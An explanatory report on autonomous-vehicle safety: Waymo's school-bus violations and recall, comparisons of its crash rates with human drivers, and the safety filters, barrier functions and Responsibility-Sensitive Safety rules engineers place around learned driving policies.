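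All American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove round its front and down its other side, passing near children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had probably happened before, because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

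Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December and explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of certain vehicles, including public buses and school buses. After a car stopped for a school bus, its software could classify the car as blocking the bus and make it drive on to clear the way.

This feature already existed, but it caused the problem only after a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo rolled the release out widely in mid-September and recorded the first known event on 22 September. By 17 November it had updated every affected car so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying still for a school bus. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault.

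The cars were therefore trying to give way, based on a wrong prediction, rather than pushing past the buses to save time. But the fault involved the same trade-off that Ludwick described, between obeying a rule to stop and not obstructing traffic.

### Violations after the recall

The violations continued after the update. The Austin school district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The district had asked Waymo to stop operating at times when children get on and off buses, and said the company refused. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported 23 incidents in Austin by late January and nine in Atlanta since May 2025.

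Waymo replied that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters every week. If so, violations were rare, but the exact number of encounters is needed to calculate a rate. In December, NHTSA asked for that number in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

At least one of the later violations involved a human mistake. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

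In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Schools were closed for part of that period, so there were fewer chances for violations.

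Another federal investigation concerns how cautiously the cars drive near schools. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) noted that there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph. But the comparison concerns how quickly the car reacted, and a careful driver might have been going slower to begin with. NHTSA is examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools at drop-off times.

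### Tesla's driving profiles

Tesla lets the driver choose how assertively the car drives. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, which requires a driver ready to take over, offers profiles such as Chill, Hurry and Mad Max. Tesla released Mad Max in October 2025, and it is designed to drive faster and change lanes more often. That month, NHTSA said that it was seeking information from Tesla about the profile and that the driver remained responsible for obeying traffic laws.

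The driver chooses the profile, but Tesla decides how the car drives under each one. A company could build such profiles by training one policy under many reward weights, as Apple did in Gigaflow, or by writing limits on speed and lane changes by hand. A Mad Max mode therefore does not show that a policy learned to drive that way.

### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

On its safety website, Waymo compares its crash rate with that of people driving in the same cities. It calculates the human rate from police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles people drive, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding motorways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because crash rates differ between neighbourhoods.

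Waymo also adjusts its benchmark for crashes with any injury to include those that people never report to the police, an estimated 32% of the total, so every 68 reported crashes count as 100. By June 2026, its cars had been in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the benchmark of 3.77. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

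Waymo applies no such correction to serious injuries or airbag deployments. It counts every crash its cars are in, whoever was at fault.

### What independent researchers accept and dispute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, used a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026, *Rise of the machines*) read companies' descriptions of crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They found 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars between 2021 and 2024.

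*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the main results of Waymo's peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles.

| Comparison | Miles driven by Waymo | Outcome | Waymo compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's peer-reviewed study | 56.7 million | Suspected serious injuries | 85% fewer |
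| Waymo's figures to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| Waymo's figures to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Crashes people would probably report | 68% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Injury claims | 92% fewer |

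The methods all show that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do, but their estimates of the reduction differ, especially in San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. Teoh and colleagues' rates give a reduction of about 76% for injury crashes and 35% for all crashes that people would probably report.

Much of the disagreement is about how often human drivers crash. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. They covered the wider urban area and did not adjust for unreported crashes or for the streets Waymo uses most. Adjusting for unreported crashes would raise their figure only to about 1.9, so the choice of streets probably explains much of the remaining gap, although the years and definitions also differ.

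Teoh and colleagues also caution that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not by itself make the cars "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. In the insurance analysis, comparing Waymo only with people in newer cars, which often have automatic safety features, made little difference, and Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims.

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated the size of this effect for driverless cars from several companies. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving a driverless car caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

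### Did crash rates change after the shift?

Teoh's and Jang's comparisons end in 2024, before the reported change in driving style. Waymo's running totals allow a rough comparison with later driving. The most useful figure is the number of crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle. The federal reporting rules changed in June 2025, but companies still have to report these crashes. The table comes from subtracting earlier totals from later ones:

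| Miles driven by Waymo | Airbag crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| First 71.1 million | 34 | 0.48 |
| Next 149.5 million, to March 2026 | 32 | 0.21 |
| Next 50.7 million, April to June 2026 | 13 | 0.26 |

Judging by NHTSA's mileage figures, the fleet had driven roughly 120 million miles when most of it received the August 2025 software. The second row therefore includes driving from before and after the update, while the third includes only driving after it. The third row's rate is about half that of the first 71.1 million miles. The slight rise from the second row to the third could easily be chance, because the 95% confidence interval for a rate based on 13 crashes is about 0.14 to 0.44.

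Easier roads probably don't explain the long-term fall, since the human benchmark barely changed, going from 1.65 to 1.61 airbag crashes per million miles. But Waymo repeatedly updated its software and expanded its service during this time, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of assertiveness. Crashes did not become more common overall, though the totals leave out near misses and so cannot be used to tell whether the cars now leave smaller safety margins.

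### Can assertiveness prevent crashes?

A car that brakes or hesitates unexpectedly may be hit from behind, so driving more decisively could lower that risk. Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo has 48% fewer of these than human drivers, its smallest reduction for any crash type, compared with 96% fewer crashes between vehicles at junctions.

In most of these crashes, the other driver hit the Waymo car. Teoh and colleagues counted two reportable two-vehicle crashes in which a driverless Waymo hit the car in front, and 13 in which another driver hit the Waymo from behind. Per mile, Waymos hit the car in front 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The 40% difference could be due to chance, because its confidence interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often.

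Jang found that in sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, the driverless car was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. This could mean that passive cars were getting in the way, as Ludwick argued, but some may have stopped for passengers or to avoid the crash. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars were no more likely to be stationary than human-driven ones, so Jang's data do not show that hesitation caused those crashes.

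Waymo's recent figures don't establish that its shift reduced rear-end crashes, although a large reduction might have shown up in them. Up to March 2026, its cars had been in 73 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, or 0.33 per million miles. In the following three months, they were in 15 more, or 0.30 per million miles. The difference is small, and the earlier total already includes about six months of driving after the August release.

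### How much of the assertiveness was learned?

Neither Ludwick's comments nor the recall filing indicates how much of the cars' behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. Waymo's researchers have published research on a planner trained partly with reinforcement learning, but this does not show that its robotaxis use such a planner.

Several different changes could make a car more assertive. In the earlier example of joining a busy road, a planner with a collision penalty of C should join when the chance of a collision is below 1/(1 + C). If the designers also subtract w for holding up traffic, the limit rises to

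(1 + w) / (1 + C)

When C is 49, setting w to 0.5 raises the acceptable risk from 2% to 3%. A reward-trained policy could learn to accept the higher risk, and a hand-written planner that compares the same penalties would behave the same way.

A change in prediction could have a similar effect, even if no one changes the penalties. If new software estimates the risk of joining at 1.5% where the old software estimated 4%, the car will go where it used to wait. That is an improvement if the new estimate is right, but it makes the car more dangerous if the estimate is wrong. The school-bus fault arose this way, from a new prediction method combined with a priority engineers had already built in.

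The cars may also have become skilled enough to use smaller gaps at the same risk, which would be consistent with the fall in airbag crashes. But Ludwick described assertiveness as something Waymo had aimed for, not a habit its engineers discovered after training. The school-bus violations were unintended, and NHTSA has asked Waymo to explain its software's decisions in each case.

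## What hard limits do engineers place around learned policies, and what do they cost?

Road testing cannot easily rule out rare, fatal mistakes by a learned driver. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) estimates that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that a car causes a thousand times fewer deaths per hour than human drivers. Any change to the planning software would mean driving those miles again. By June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven less than 1% of that distance.

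Engineers impose limits from outside the policy. They can clip its commands, bar it from an area, correct dangerous actions with a safety filter, or hand control to a simpler program. These limits usually prevent some failures, but they can slow a robot down or leave it stuck. In experiments, the loss of performance depended heavily on whether the policy had been trained with the limit.

### Clipping commands and fencing off areas

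Clipping replaces any command beyond a fixed limit with the limit itself. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested a small drone with its commanded tilt limited to 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees) in each direction. The caps on game agents' action rates were similar, but their purpose was fairness.

Clipping is simple and works even if the policy's output is nonsense, but the limit is the same in every situation. The earlier example robot, which brakes at 5 m/s² and may not see a wall until it is 5 metres away, would need a speed cap of 7.07 m/s to stop in time, and that cap would also slow it down in an open field.

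A fence keeps a robot inside a permitted area. In simulation, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues rewarded a drone for following a figure-eight path but set the position limits 5% inside the path's full extent. Even a perfect policy would lose some reward, because part of the path lay outside the fence. A fence can also apply only at certain times of day, and the Austin school district in effect asked Waymo for one of this kind.

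To stay inside a boundary, a moving robot has to brake before it reaches the edge, and how early depends on its speed. Safety filters are designed to account for this.

### One step of a safety filter

A common type of filter starts with a function h(x), where x is the robot's state, such as its position and speed. Engineers choose h so that the safe states are those with

h(x) ≥ 0

The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

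dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

where α is a positive number. In other words, h may fall no faster than in proportion to its value. It can drop quickly while the robot is far from danger, but it cannot drop at all once it reaches zero, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. If some available command always satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the method, describes applications to cars and to robots that walk across stepping stones.

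Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a wall, and its policy sets its speed directly. Then h is the distance to the wall minus 1. If the robot is 3 metres away, h is 2. Driving towards the wall at speed v reduces h by v metres per second, so with α at 2 the condition becomes

v ≤ 2 × 2 = 4 m/s

If the policy proposes 5 m/s, the filter sends the closest permitted speed, 4 m/s, to the wheels. If the policy proposes 3 m/s, the filter passes it on unchanged. After a tenth of a second at 4 m/s, the robot is 2.6 metres from the wall and its limit has fallen to 3.2 m/s.

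α determines how early the filter intervenes. At 3 metres, the speed limit would be 1 m/s with α at 0.5 and 20 m/s with α at 10. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* that another family of filters typically intervenes only at the edge of the safe set. Their method converts such a set into a barrier function, so that engineers can use one number to set how strongly the filter intervenes.

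Most real robots cannot change speed instantly, which makes h harder to choose. A robot that is 3 metres from the wall, moving at 6 m/s and able to brake at 5 m/s², needs 3.6 metres to stop. It will hit the wall whatever the filter does, although h is still 2. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) covers the related mathematical problem that arises when a command has no immediate effect on h. One solution is to subtract the stopping distance as well:

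h = distance − 1 − v²/2a

where a is the available braking. This gives −1.6 for the robot in the example, so a filter that used this h would have made it brake earlier.

Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that a filter's safety rules may conflict with the limits of the motors, leaving no permitted command. For systems with simple (linear) physics, they derive tests to find out in advance where this can happen.

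### How the assumptions set a car's following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a set of limits for automated cars called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). No car can guarantee that others will never hit it, so RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash. Under its five rules, the car must not hit another car from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must also take care where visibility is poor and avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an attempt to separate acceptable, assertive driving from unacceptable, aggressive driving.

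The rule for following another car assumes that the leader suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The follower may keep accelerating until it responds, and then brakes at some minimum rate. The safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

where v is the follower's speed, u is the leader's speed, ρ is the response time and a is the follower's acceleration during that time. The follower then brakes at b or more, and the leader brakes at B or less. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

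Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² during it, and braking of at least 4 m/s² for the follower and at most 8 for the leader. The follower travels 10.25 metres before it responds and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 55.1 metres to stop, while the leader needs 25. The safe gap is therefore

10.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column shows how many 5-metre cars could pass in an hour if each kept exactly the safe gap.

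| Assumption changed | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| Follower brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m | 2,670 |
| Leader brakes at 6 m/s² or less | 32.0 m | 1,940 |
| Follower responds in 1 second | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| Leader can stop instantly | 65.4 m | 1,020 |

Raising the follower's assumed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² nearly halves the required gap, even if the car and its policy stay the same. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that assuming extremely hard braking by the leader would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to help set these values, which could differ between human drivers and automated cars and between dry and icy roads.

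When the gap becomes too short, the car may not accelerate at more than *a* during the response time. After that, it must brake at *b* or more until the gap is safe again. If several cars are too close, it calculates the highest acceleration allowed for each one and obeys the lowest of these limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule will never hit the one in front, as long as the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that no collisions occur, but only for movement along the lane.

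### What Waymo and NVIDIA run on their cars

A monitor can also switch control to a simpler program when it classifies the learned policy's plan as unsafe. The simpler program may only need to stop the vehicle, so engineers can check it more thoroughly. Agile But Safe similarly switches a running robot to a recovery policy, but that policy is also learned.

NVIDIA runs a rule-based driving system beside its learned one. TechInformed's *CES 2026* reports chief executive Jensen Huang as saying that the car returns to a "simpler, safer guardrail system" when an evaluator is not confident about a situation. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes this pairing in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which had the best overall result in Euro NCAP's 2025 safety tests. That result also reflects crash protection and ordinary emergency braking, so it does not show how well the handover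 works.

The handover also depends on whether the evaluator detects situations the learned system can't handle. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as KataGo's overconfidence shows, although KataGo was evaluating its own position and NVIDIA uses a separate evaluator.

According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains its driving model with reinforcement learning in simulation, and a separate layer on the car verifies the paths the model generates. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer a "hard backstop" that checks every path against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer itself uses AI techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it is not just a list of fixed rules.

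Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said that purely end-to-end systems, which turn sensor data directly into steering commands, could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants for the industry also favour Waymo over newer competitors.

In its descriptions, Waymo does not say how often the layer rejects a path, how much time this adds to journeys, or why a layer that checks traffic laws did not stop the cars from passing school buses. The layer may have relied on the same mistaken information as the planner, such as the remote worker's wrong answer in Austin.

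### How much performance does a filter cost?

In theory, a safety filter need not reduce performance below that of the best policy that is always safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged. Because such a filter blocks only actions that a safe policy would never take, a policy trained through it can approach the performance of the best safe policy. An unsafe policy may still be faster.

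Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car that either drove to a goal among pillars or circled quickly inside a walled square. One filter used a learned estimate of whether the current state was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and allowed the action only if the car could stop safely.

The stopping filter prevented every violation in five training runs on each task. The filter based on a learned estimate allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two training methods without a filter. Policies trained with either filter finished with scores at least as high as the unfiltered policies. In the circling task, the stopping filter also sped up learning, probably because the car spent less of its practice driving into walls.

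These tests suited the stopping filter because nothing else on the course moved. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, so a filter for real traffic cannot treat stopping as safe everywhere.

Adding a filter after training more clearly lowers performance. In their simulated drone test, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues awarded up to 250 points for following the path closely. A policy trained without a filter or any penalty for violations averaged 222 points when flown unfiltered and 200 when a filter was added. A policy trained with the filter averaged 214 with it on. The unfiltered flights scored highest partly because the drone could leave the permitted area.

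The filter made less difference on the real drone once training discouraged violations. A policy trained with neither the filter nor a penalty for violations averaged 264 out of a possible 375 points when flying with the filter. A policy trained with the penalty averaged 312, and the best policy trained with the filter averaged 316. Each average comes from five flights.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested filters in a competitive game between simulated four-legged robots. In one version, both robots try to be the first to reach the opposite end of a small field. In the second, one robot attacks and the other defends. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

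The researchers trained robots with four common safety methods and later added a filter to each. They compared these with robots that had used the same filter throughout training. Each cell gives the share of games won, then the share without a safety violation.

| Training method | Race, no filter | Race, filter added later | Attack and defence, no filter | Attack and defence, filter added later |
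|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run ends after a violation | 56%, 84% | 51%, 88% | 68%, 70% | 46%, 69% |
| Fixed penalty | 53%, 76% | 54%, 89% | 51%, 69% | 42%, 77% |
| Adjustable penalty | 37%, 69% | 45%, 92% | 63%, 68% | 50%, 76% |
| Limit on expected violations | 38%, 65% | 41%, 84% | 22%, 47% | 31%, 71% |

Robots that trained with the filter won 77% of their races and avoided violations in 90% of them. They won 78% of their attack-and-defence games and avoided violations in 88%.

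In the race, adding the filter after training made every method safer and changed win rates only modestly. In the attack-and-defence game, it cut the first method's win rate by 22 percentage points without making it safer. Wu and colleagues attribute the weak results of late filtering to policies that often propose unsafe actions, which the filter then has to keep interrupting. A robot that trains with the filter can learn tactics that rarely trigger it.

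Even the best robots broke a safety limit in about a tenth of their games, because the filter was itself a learned approximation. In ten attacks against a human defender on real hardware, a robot trained with the filter scored seven times and committed two violations. The best robot trained without a filter scored five times and committed four violations, but ten attempts are too few to establish a difference between the two robots.

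### Hazards and errors outside the model

A filter protects only against the dangers its designers described. In Wu's game, the safety measure covered the ground, the edge of the field and the opponent, so a filter built on it would not stop the robot from running into a referee.

The following-distance rule has a similar weakness, because it assumes the leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If the leader hits a stationary lorry, it may stop almost at once. A follower 40.4 metres behind could still stop in time if it braked at 8 m/s² instead of the assumed 4, since it would need 37.8 metres. If it were only 22 metres behind, it would hit the wreck at about 16 m/s with the same braking. The pessimistic assumption about the follower's brakes therefore also protects it against a sudden stop by the leader, which the rule leaves out.

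The physics in a filter's model can be wrong too. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) analysed how barrier functions perform when the real system differs from the model. Engineers can allow for such differences, but a larger allowance makes the filter more restrictive. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured errors of up to 0.127 between their model and the behaviour of a real drone. Because the largest errors were outliers, they designed the filter for errors of up to 0.052, so its guarantee did not cover the worst errors they had measured.

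Sensing errors affect even a filter with a perfect model of the physics. In the following-distance example, suppose the sensors report the leader's speed as 20 m/s when it is really 18. The leader would then stop in almost 5 metres less than expected, so the filter would allow a gap of 40.4 metres when the safe minimum is 45.1. Both Wu's robots and Pizarro Bejarano's real drone used external tracking systems, so their results are weak evidence of how the filters would work with ordinary onboard sensors.

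Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent systems should be able to detect every object. NVIDIA gives its second driving system its own perception software and planner, which should help if the learned system misses something. But two systems can still miss the same object, for example if fog impairs sensors they share.

### When the safest command is to stay put

A filter that makes the smallest possible correction can leave a robot stuck. Suppose an obstacle stands between a robot and its goal, and the policy keeps outputting a command to drive straight ahead. The closest safe command is to drive straight ahead more slowly, so the robot creeps up to the edge of the safe set and stays there, because every later step produces the same command and the same correction. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these unwanted resting points and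 cases where the robot repeats a cycle forever.

A filter can also make a robot jerk back and forth, which engineers call chattering, because the policy pushes towards the limit and the filter keeps pushing back. In Pizarro Bejarano's simulations, the drone's commands changed less than half as sharply when the policy had trained with the filter as when the filter was added to a policy trained without a filter or penalty.

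In traffic, a long following distance encourages other drivers to move into the gap. If a 5-metre car enters the middle of a 40.4-metre gap, the car behind has less than 18 metres left. Depending on the new car's speed, the car behind may have to brake until its gap is safe again, and then another driver can move in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also reject a version of RSS that allows a lane change only if nobody else has to adjust, because a car obeying that rule would block traffic in most countries.

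Counting violations can hide this kind of failure. In ten defences against a human attacker, one of Wu's robots trained without a filter committed no violations but never held off the attacker, because it moved passively across the field.

Training with the filter should reduce stalling, because a policy earns little reward when it gets stuck and more when it finds another way round. But this works only if the policy encounters such obstacles in training and explores enough to get past them.

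### What happens when engineers remove the filter

Policies trained behind a filter can come to depend on it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested this in simulation by switching the filter off. During training, they had subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changed a command:

r − w × (size of the correction)²

where w sets how much corrections count. The table gives the average scores, out of 250:

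| Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter or a penalty | 200 | 222 |
| With the filter, w = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| With the filter, w = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| With the filter, w = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| With the filter, w = 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a small penalty, the drone relied almost entirely on the filter. Raising w to 10 prevented the collapse and lowered its score only slightly, although its results without the filter varied much more. Every policy still broke some limits once the filter was off, but those trained with larger penalties did so less often because they had learned some of the restraint that the filter imposed.

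Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recommend keeping the filter on. The policy's dependence on it then does no harm as long as the filter works. Training with the filter also cut violations from 83% of training steps to 0.2%, which would matter most for a policy that learns on a real robot. Each step took about five times as long to compute in the simpler simulator, but the drone needed far fewer steps to learn. With simulated versions of the drone's own software, each step took only slightly longer.

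Some developers deliberately leave safety to the filter. In *FAITH* (2026), the policy trains through a filter and its reward contains no safety term, so the reward does not have to balance speed against safety. The filter learns at the same time from stored experience that includes earlier dangerous situations, so that it can still handle them as the policy changes.

*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a filter with one penalty for breaking a limit and another for changing the controller's command. If the second penalty is too large, the filter can get a higher reward by allowing some violations, so its designers have to decide how heavily to penalize violations relative to changed commands.
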